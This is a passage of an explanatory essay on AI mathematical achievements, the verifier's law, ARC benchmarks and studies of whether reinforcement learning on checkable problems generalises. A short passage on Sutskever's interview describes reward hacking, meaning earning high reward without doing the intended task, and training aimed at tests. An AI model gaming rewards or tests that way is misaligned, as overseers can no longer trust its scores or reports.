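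Estimates of the marking time also differ. Brown spoke of hours, while the Grand Challenge proposal gave about ten minutes for a student's solution. The model's writing may be part of the reason its proofs were slow to verify. Wei called their style "a little atrocious", since the team had not trained hard for readability.

OpenAI has not published the training method. It may have had another model grade complete proofs, rewarded correct final answers to problems with an answer key, or used some mixture of the two. Grading proofs would be relevant to tasks such as writing essays and business plans, and rewarding final answers much less so. Wei said that the early signs of success were improvements on hard-to-verify tasks, whereas earlier RL had concentrated on verifiable rewards. That suggests a method closer to proof grading, but outsiders cannot tell how broadly it applies without knowing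 which tasks improved.

OpenAI's best reply came from another of its researchers, Jerry Tworek, who wrote on X that the company had done very little work specific to the IMO. He said the same RL system had also produced an agent that could operate a computer and a program that came second to one human in a coding contest, both of which appeared that week. This is good evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had built a system only for olympiad problems, but weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to verify, because a computer scored the coding contest and many of an agent's tasks, such as booking the right flight, are easy to check afterwards.

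The model gave no answer to problem six, which may be a more promising sign. Hsu said that the team had used a lot of computing power on the problem and that the model reported having no answer instead of making one up. Brown described a Stanford mathematics professor who sent in the same hard problem after each new release. Earlier models had returned wrong answers, while this one responded that it could not solve the problem. A model that can detect its own failures would be especially useful where people cannot easily check its answers. But two anecdotes from mathematics do not show that this ability extends to medicine or law.

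### From perfect scores to open problems

Two months after the gold medals, OpenAI entered the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the top programming competition for university teams. The Decoder reported that its system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest, so the result supports the claim that its method is general. However, ICPC judges run each program on hidden test cases, so the result again came from work that a computer can mark.

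In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's IMO, according to the news agency AFP. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The competition was no longer a useful measure of progress, as Wei had expected. In the 2025 interview, Wei said that a contestant has an hour and a half for each olympiad problem, while a researcher might need roughly 1,500 hours for a real breakthrough. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away". Little more than a year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

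Research problems are harder than competition problems both to solve and to grade. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, unlike "short-answer or competition-style math", solutions to these problems are hard to verify without expert review. Seven months earlier, Brown had used competition proofs as the example of work that is hard to verify. The two statements are compatible because difficulty comes in degrees, but together they imply that olympiad proofs are easier to verify than research proofs.

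In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. At the start of August, the company followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an early version of its Astra model, each with a proof in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a 2026 post of the same title that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Readers need that number to judge how reliable the model is, since the ten solutions could have come from 20 attempts or from 10,000.

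### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's next release included the number of attempts. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI's figure, cited by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer in *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. It solved special cases in another 27% of the 372.

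Mathematicians had not managed to solve these problems, so a 6% success rate means more than it would in an examination. Most of the results also took little effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that they generally came from one prompt to a single agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average computing for each result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service.

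Counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found, made up only 21% of the model's results. Most of the others were general proofs, including one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in narrowing slivers at the edges of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part below 1/8. OpenAI said that this result needed more than its standard procedure.

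Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The post explains that the code does not always check a paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture.

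Even when the code states the main theorem, someone has to check that it does so correctly. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be 0, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. A slip that made a theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass. The zeta result carries little risk of this because its statement takes only nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library.

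OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Errors could still spread, because some of the papers depend on others. For example, the model's 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release.

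### Mathematicians' objections

Few of the critics denied that the model could prove theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven experts on formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, wrote that AI had become "remarkably good" at proving them, both in Lean and in ordinary language. They worried about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they thought doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

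Many objections were about understanding. A comment that the HigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon said most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. It added that a computer scientist had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite one of them and got a better version. An organisation of professional mathematicians that wants to protect human mathematics from AI called the publication of over 700 papers at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted its statement, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*.

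Others objected to OpenAI's conduct. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio, who wanted the company held to the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting those standards. For the October release, it consulted an independent advisory group and promised better citations and explanations in future. But it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Outsiders could check the proofs, but without access to the model they could not repeat the experiment or measure the success rate themselves.

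The complaints about readability also bear on generality. A paper has to be correct, but it should also explain why the result is true and how it relates to earlier work. Lean can check only correctness, and the model did much better at that than at explaining the result or relating it to earlier work. Spangher and colleagues found the same gap on a mathematics question site.

### Beyond mathematics

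The October results are strong evidence of the model's depth and breadth within mathematics. The problems came from geometry, algebra, number theory and computer science, and nobody had solved them before, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. A single system solved them, mostly without special preparation for each. This makes it a general model of mathematical proof, much more general than AlphaProof was in 2024, when people had to translate each problem and a separate system did the geometry.

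The results provide less evidence about other fields, partly because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. The success of a plan to shorten hospital waiting times, for example, depends on staff, patients and budgets that no document fully describes. A model could reason flawlessly from a wrong assumption about how nurses will respond to a new rota, and nobody would find the mistake by rereading the plan.

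A 6% success rate on open problems is a major achievement in mathematics because people can discard the failures and keep the proofs that hold up. If a consultant's advice were good 6% of the time and clients could not tell when, they would do better to ignore all of it. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, so someone or something other than Lean must have judged those proofs good enough to publish. If nearly all of them survive expert review, that would be evidence that the model, or the people at OpenAI, can pick out sound mathematical arguments without a formal verifier, but it would not show that they can do the same outside mathematics.

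OpenAI made a narrower claim in October 2026 than Wei and Brown had made the year before. It said it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics, and that testing its models on "mathematics and other sciences" would help it develop tools for those fields. DeepMind had presented its olympiad results as steps towards AGI, but also planned to combine language models with formal systems instead of relying on one general technique.

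Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that mathematical AI could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. This could happen without any transfer of skill from mathematics to those fields. For example, if a model proves a theorem that leads to a faster method for reconstructing medical scans, patients benefit even if the model is no better at diagnosis than before.

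## Two limiting views: ability follows what can be checked, and wins reflect practice

OpenAI's mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can solve problems that experts had failed to solve. Some researchers accept all such wins but think the labs drew too broad a conclusion from them. Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy argue that AI improves fastest where a program can check its answers, so its wins are largely on checkable problems. François Chollet, Melanie Mitchell and Ilya Sutskever argue that success at a task may reflect heavy preparation for that task more than general ability.

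### The verifier's law

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. Jason Wei, an AI researcher (not Alexander Wei of OpenAI's olympiad team), calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he points out that checking can also take as much work as solving, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

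Jason Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this the verifier's law. He expects AI to solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
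3. Checking in bulk: the verifier can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

These conditions matter because a neural network learns in many small steps, and each step needs a useful signal. AlphaZero could finish millions of games in a day, while a trial of the diet would produce one result after several years.

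The table applies the conditions to five tasks. All but Go are based on Jason Wei's examples, but the ratings are not his.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | In bulk | Low noise | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a whole game, not for one move | Win rate over many games |
| Competition mathematics with numerical answers | Yes | With an answer key | With an answer key | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | Success rate over many attempts |
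| Web software | On whether it works, less on its design | With tests | With tests | Depends on the tests | Share of tests passed |
| Essay | No | No | No | No | Readers can rank essays but often disagree |
| Hypothesis about a diet | Yes | No | No | Only in large trials | Size of the effect |

The essay is hard to check because readers may never agree on which one is best. A trial could settle the question about the diet, but it would take far too long to use in training.

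Jason Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. If an expert spends ten hours writing tests for a program, and each check then takes one second, checking 100,000 attempts takes about 28 hours of computer time. Reading each attempt for ten minutes would take almost 17,000 hours. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up many checks but leaves out obscure players.

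### Karpathy's version

Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best sign that a computer would take over a job was that someone could specify the work as fixed steps, as in bookkeeping, whereas now it is that a model can practise the work. Such practice requires an environment in which the model can start again, make many attempts efficiently and automatically receive a reward for each one.

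A programming exercise meets all three requirements because a computer can restore the original files and run the tests again, but a negotiation with a real supplier doesn't, because the supplier remembers the last offer. According to Karpathy, skill at work that doesn't meet the requirements has to come from imitation, which is weaker, or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". He therefore expects creative and strategic work, and tasks that need context and common sense, to lag behind mathematics and code.

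Hassabis's rule for choosing scientific problems also requires plenty of data or a good simulator, and that extra condition turns out to be important.

### Whether the law predicts anything

Jason Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it doesn't meet the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks would therefore capture little of AI's progress on work that is hard to verify, even if that progress were just as fast. A proper test of the law would have experts grade such work, slowly and at some expense, and compare how fast AI improves at it with how fast AI improves at checkable work.

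The law is also somewhat hard to disprove. The word "proportional" suggests that verifiability can be measured, but it has no unit. If AI keeps failing at an easily checked task, a defender of the law can say that the task is impossible to solve.

Jason Wei makes one prediction that could be proved wrong within a few years. He believes AI will by then have solved every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can check that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one, so every valid attempt gets a precise score. AlphaEvolve has made progress on problems of this kind.

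An exact score doesn't help a learner that never earns a point, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Jason Wei suggests turning right-or-wrong results into a graded reward by averaging over many examples, but the average is still zero if the learner fails every one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, set two conditions for reliably automating a task with existing methods: the pretraining data must cover enough knowledge of the task, and the task must provide verifiable feedback. This account is more accurate than the verifier's law, and it also fits the poor predictions of RNA structure at CASP16, where data were scarce.

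A summary of a 2026 interview with Karpathy, posted on MarketNews, adds that a model's strengths also depend on what laboratories chose to train. For example, GPT-4 may have become better at chess because its training data contained much more chess. The summary expresses this as a rough formula:

**capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value**

Taken literally, this product is zero if any factor is zero, so a model should gain nothing on a task that no laboratory trained it to do. The formula is only a sketch. Still, if RL on mathematics and code made a model much better at unrelated work that nobody can score, verifiability would limit AI much less than Karpathy suggests.

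Amodei reports that such gains already occur, though he still has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify. Labs can also make unverifiable work verifiable, as DeepMind did when it translated mathematics problems into Lean. Pretraining, which Karpathy might class as imitation, has already taught models to write and translate without a verifier. Verifiability therefore explains where RL has worked best, but it doesn't permanently limit what AI can learn.

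### Skill that practice can buy

A person who plays chess well probably has other abilities too, because people learn chess through memory, planning and study, which are useful elsewhere. Chollet (2019), then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for machines, which can reach the same skill in other ways. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell expected chess to require many general abilities. When Deep Blue won in 1997, its makers had learned how to build a chess program, but little that was useful beyond similar board games. Chollet concludes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

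Chollet describes two ways to produce skill without general ability. Designers can build in their own knowledge of a task, as they did with Deep Blue, or they can supply unlimited training data. As an extreme example of the second, he imagines a large table that lists situations in a video game, with a good action beside each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its action. With enough entries, it could master any video game that can generate unlimited data, but if the game's rules changed, the table would be useless.

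Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota 2 come to nearly 400 million hours, almost 40,000 times the 10,000 hours a human professional might practise. OpenAI Five won the match, but by Chollet's measure the professional is far more intelligent, unless people start with much more useful built-in knowledge. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this kind of efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

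Chollet's evidence varied in strength. He called OpenAI Five very brittle because ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days. A few teams did, but it won nearly all its public games. His point about its narrow range of heroes was stronger, since he says a strong human player can play a new hero well on the first try. His remark that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games was reasonable in 2019, but AlphaProof has since applied AlphaZero's algorithm to mathematics.

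The psychologist Gary Marcus had already examined the knowledge built into DeepMind's Go programs. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. AlphaGo Zero was built with the rules of Go, tree search, and network layers that recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

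Marcus compares the Go programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He infers that tree search and built-in rules partly explain the Go programs' superior play. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go, failed, and never reported the result, but he offers no evidence. DeepMind's later results weaken his case without overturning it, because MuZero no longer needed the rules for its search but still used tree search.

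Marcus sees this built-in structure as a reason to build more of the right structure into AI, while Chollet wants tests to account for the help it gives before anyone treats a high score as a sign of intelligence.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) objects to the common practice of announcing wins as early steps towards general AI, as enthusiasts did with Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls this the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuous path, so that any improvement counts as progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

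GPT-3 now looks like a poor example, because its successors can write software and prove new theorems. Unlike Deep Blue, it was a step towards more general systems. Mitchell's warning still applies to judging a new win, since both systems impressed people at the time and only later work showed this difference between them.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever applied the argument about practice to reasoning models in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He described models that do well on very hard tests but fail at simple work. In his example, a user points out a bug, and the model apologises and introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

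To explain this, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems and memorises the techniques, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so, because labs collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

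Sutskever also suggested how laboratories might train for tests without meaning to. Someone has to decide what a model will practise during RL, and he said that teams take inspiration from the tests when they build RL environments because they want good results when a new model comes out. Patel joked that the researchers were the ones doing the "real reward hacking", a term for earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Sutskever runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and was describing what he had heard about other companies, so this is an informed guess rather than a documented practice.

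The comparison is persuasive partly because it assumes the second student is unusually talented. Someone who does very well after 100 hours probably is, and Sutskever says this student has the "it" factor. The example shows that when two students have the same score, the one who practised less is likely to be better at learning other things, but it doesn't show that the other student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm.

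The hours also matter less for a model than for a person. A student who spends 10,000 hours on one subject has less time for others, but a company can train a model on many subjects at once and give copies to millions of users. Patel raised a version of this reply, that laboratories could add environments for good judgment and useful applications. He also asked whether it would be better to find a method by which training in one environment improves a model at something else. Adding environments could produce a very useful model, but only for work that somebody can score or similar work.

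Sometimes people want a system to practise on the test. Jason Wei notes that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a single unsolved problem because the solution to that problem is the goal. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure if people want the system only for that task. A proof about the Riemann zeta function is worth having however much the model practised. The practice is a problem only when people treat the proof as evidence that the model can do other things.

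### What happened to ARC

Chollet designed a test that developers could not prepare for, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to draw a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and some of the puzzles are kept secret.

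In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make real progress on ARC, and he called his claims about what solving it would mean highly speculative. Two harder versions have since been released. The early results in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*. The contest winners had much less computing power than the later models, so the table makes improvement on the two older versions look faster than it was.

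| Test | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 98.5%, several models in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, best model at release | 99.95%, GPT-6 in September 2026 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a reasoning model called o3 scored 75.7% on the original test, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, Mitchell objected that a solver should not need much specific training, and proposed testing such systems on variants of the puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings.

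Keeping puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on similar ones. It can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning, then repeat the process. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning team in the 2025 contest used a related method to produce about 103,000 valid practice puzzles.

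Chollet and colleagues think that large labs' models have benefited from similar preparation, whether or not anyone intended it. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, their prompt gave colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell how much this raised its score.

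For ARC-AGI-3, they replaced the puzzles with small games that come with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Of the 135 games, 110 are secret, and these differ from the public ones in difficulty and in how they work. The score for each level compares the number of actions that a good human player needed, h, with the number that the AI used, a:

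**level score = (h / a)², with a cap slightly above 1**

If the person needs 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finished only the first, using four times as many actions as the person, would score about 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar overall score for GPT-5.5, 0.43%. An AI with a very low score can therefore still have had some partial success.

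An early experiment supported Chollet's argument about preparation. Researchers looked at only three of the public games while designing harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game and organises its work. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The designers' strategy helped only with games it happened to suit.

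ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that less than six months later, Astra scored 99.9% on a set of secret games and used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra got the 99.9% score using OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves. With a simpler harness that carried forward only its written notes, it scored 62.7%.

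Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

This is a serious problem for the claim that AI can succeed only at the tasks it has practised. Astra had not seen the secret games, and it worked out their rules faster than most of the people who finished them. ARC Prize's analysis does not rule out that OpenAI trained it on many similar games after the format became public in March. But even with that training, Astra had to discover new rules for each game, which is much more than Chollet's table of situations could do.

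The same leaderboard shows that a high score on one version of the test does not always carry over to the next. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small fell from 81.7% to 2.55%. Differences in the harness may explain part of the gap. At its low-effort setting, Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 98% depending on the harness.

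ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, beating one test is never enough to show AGI, though each test that AI beats quickly makes the next one harder to design.

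All three versions of ARC can be scored exactly, so AI's success on them also supports Jason Wei's prediction. The results show that AI can quickly learn to handle new checkable tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about how well it can write essays, give policy advice or do other work that has no exact score.

### Four questions that separate the views

The laboratories' views and the two narrower ones lead to different predictions about the following questions.

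1. Does training on checkable problems improve other abilities? Amodei expects broad training to improve even work that is hard to verify. Karpathy expects such work to lag, and Sutskever's comparison suggests that much of the gain will stay close to what the model practised.
2. Can people build scores for work that has no answer key? If they can, the verifier's law predicts rapid progress in that work too. Chollet's argument implies that each new score may produce another practised skill without making the system more general.
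3. Do high scores predict good work outside the tests? Sutskever expects a large gap, especially where laboratories have trained with the tests in mind. On Amodei's view, the gap should shrink as training becomes more varied.
4. How far did the choice of easily scored problems produce the wins? Jason Wei's law makes that choice a large part of the explanation. Silver and colleagues expected learning from reward to work in much richer environments too, which would make board games a convenient place to start rather than the reason for success.

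## Does training on checkable problems improve other abilities?

Researchers at universities and smaller laboratories have tested the question that divides Amodei and Karpathy. They take a model with public weights, usually from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, train it on one kind of checkable problem, and compare its scores on other kinds of work before and after. In some of these experiments, training on mathematics improved programming, science and even conversation. In others, it did not improve law and made the model worse at finance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models and the tests.

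### Two ways of learning from the same mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base using only mathematics problems, about 47,000 of them. The model has 14 billion parameters and had not yet been trained as an assistant. One copy learned by RL, with a reward when its final answer matched the answer key. Other copies learned by imitation. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers trained these copies to reproduce the ones with correct answers.

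The table gives scores in percent for the RL copy and the copy that imitated the teacher's long chains of thought. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
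| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (health care) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

RL on mathematics raised the model's programming score by 11 points and its science score by 15, though the training included neither subject. Instruction following barely changed. Training by imitation improved competition mathematics almost as much as RL did, but made the model much worse at following instructions.

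RL probably did less damage because it only makes the better of the model's own answers more likely, while imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording, word by word. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and counted the words and word fragments in the reply whose ranking had changed since before the training. They found 14 after RL and 158 after imitation. The 158 included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but don't belong in a resignation email.

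To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each test they take the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. Then:

**transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)**

An index above zero means the other abilities improved along with mathematics. The RL model had an index of 79.6 on tests of other reasoning and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning, such as CoQA and IFEval. In a survey of more than 20 published reasoning models, those trained by RL also had consistently higher indices than those trained by imitation.

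The index is easy to misread because a relative gain can be very large when the starting score is low. CoQA rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, while IFEval gained 1%. Without CoQA, the index of 29.3 would be about 5. ACPBench inflates the other index in the same way, and without it that index would be about 15. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. One of the imitation models, which copied shorter solutions and barely improved at competition mathematics, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning. The individual scores are a better guide. They are good evidence that training on mathematics helps with programming and science, but weaker evidence that it helps with anything else in the table.

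### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They first used 16 tests to compare 18 published models with the models each had been trained from. On average, the trained models gained 2.87 percentage points in the areas they had practised and lost 3.19 points in other areas.

Those averages are shaky. Two of the 18, both from a project called Absolute Zero, gained 30 and 25 points in their own area, but their starting models could barely answer some of the tests. On a set of basic programming problems, one scored 0.5% and the other 5%. Without these two, the average gain in the practised areas is slightly below zero. Some of the losses look just as odd. A model called Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true. Random guessing would get about half of those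 right, so the model had almost certainly stopped giving answers in a form the grading program could read.

The second part of the work is more informative because Hu and colleagues did the training themselves. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, another on programming problems, and a third on questions from other subjects. Each copy was trained on 40,000 examples, with verifiers and the same settings.

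| Test | Before | After mathematics | After programming | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
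| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |

Training on mathematics improved scores on most of the programming tests, but training on programming did little for mathematics. Among the 18 published models, by contrast, training on either subject had helped with the other. In this experiment, neither kind of training changed the law score, and both lowered the finance score. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the work, since mathematics and programming both proceed by definite steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require a reader to weigh scattered and conflicting information.

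That may be right, but the last column of the table doesn't fit it well. The copy that practised on other subjects did worst on finance and medicine, even though these are much closer to its training. Something about the training or the grading must have lowered those scores, apart from any failure of mathematics to carry over. A model this small may also not know enough medicine, and practising algebra can teach it to check its work but not which drug treats which disease.

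This model also had little improvement to carry over. It had already learned to reason by imitation, and it gained only 4 points on AIME 2024, compared with 43 for Huan and colleagues' model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. They list this run among those that fail to generalise because the gain in mathematics was larger, at 6.5 points, but the 1.4-point gain is statistically significant. The average combines large changes in opposite directions. MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, which is too much for the model to have learned the medicine from mathematics problems, while a programming test fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

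More training may not fix the problem. As the small model's mathematics training went from 100 steps to 1,200, its average gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, but its average loss elsewhere also grew, from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### What pretraining has to do with it

Mathematics and law differ in structure and in how much of each a model has seen before RL starts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, think this prior exposure matters more than structure. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six areas, one area at a time. Three of the areas (mathematics, programming and science) are common in pretraining data. The other three are rarer: logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts a program's output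 without running it.

Mathematics, programming and science improved whichever area the model was trained on. The three rarer areas mostly improved only after training in the same area, at both model sizes. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 20 points after training in any of four areas, but its scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed after training on anything except logic and puzzles.

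Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and almost any RL seems to bring out abilities they already have from that training. If this is the right explanation, "mathematics training transfers to programming" is misleading. Step-by-step structure alone cannot explain the pattern, since logic puzzles have it as much as equations do.

Cheng and colleagues also found that, within mathematics and programming, easier tests gained a lot from training in other domains, while harder ones such as AIME gained much less. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored higher on AIME than when trained on the full mixture (21.7% versus 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises (73.1% versus 82.3%). A laboratory that chooses training problems to win a competition can therefore get less improvement in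 other abilities.

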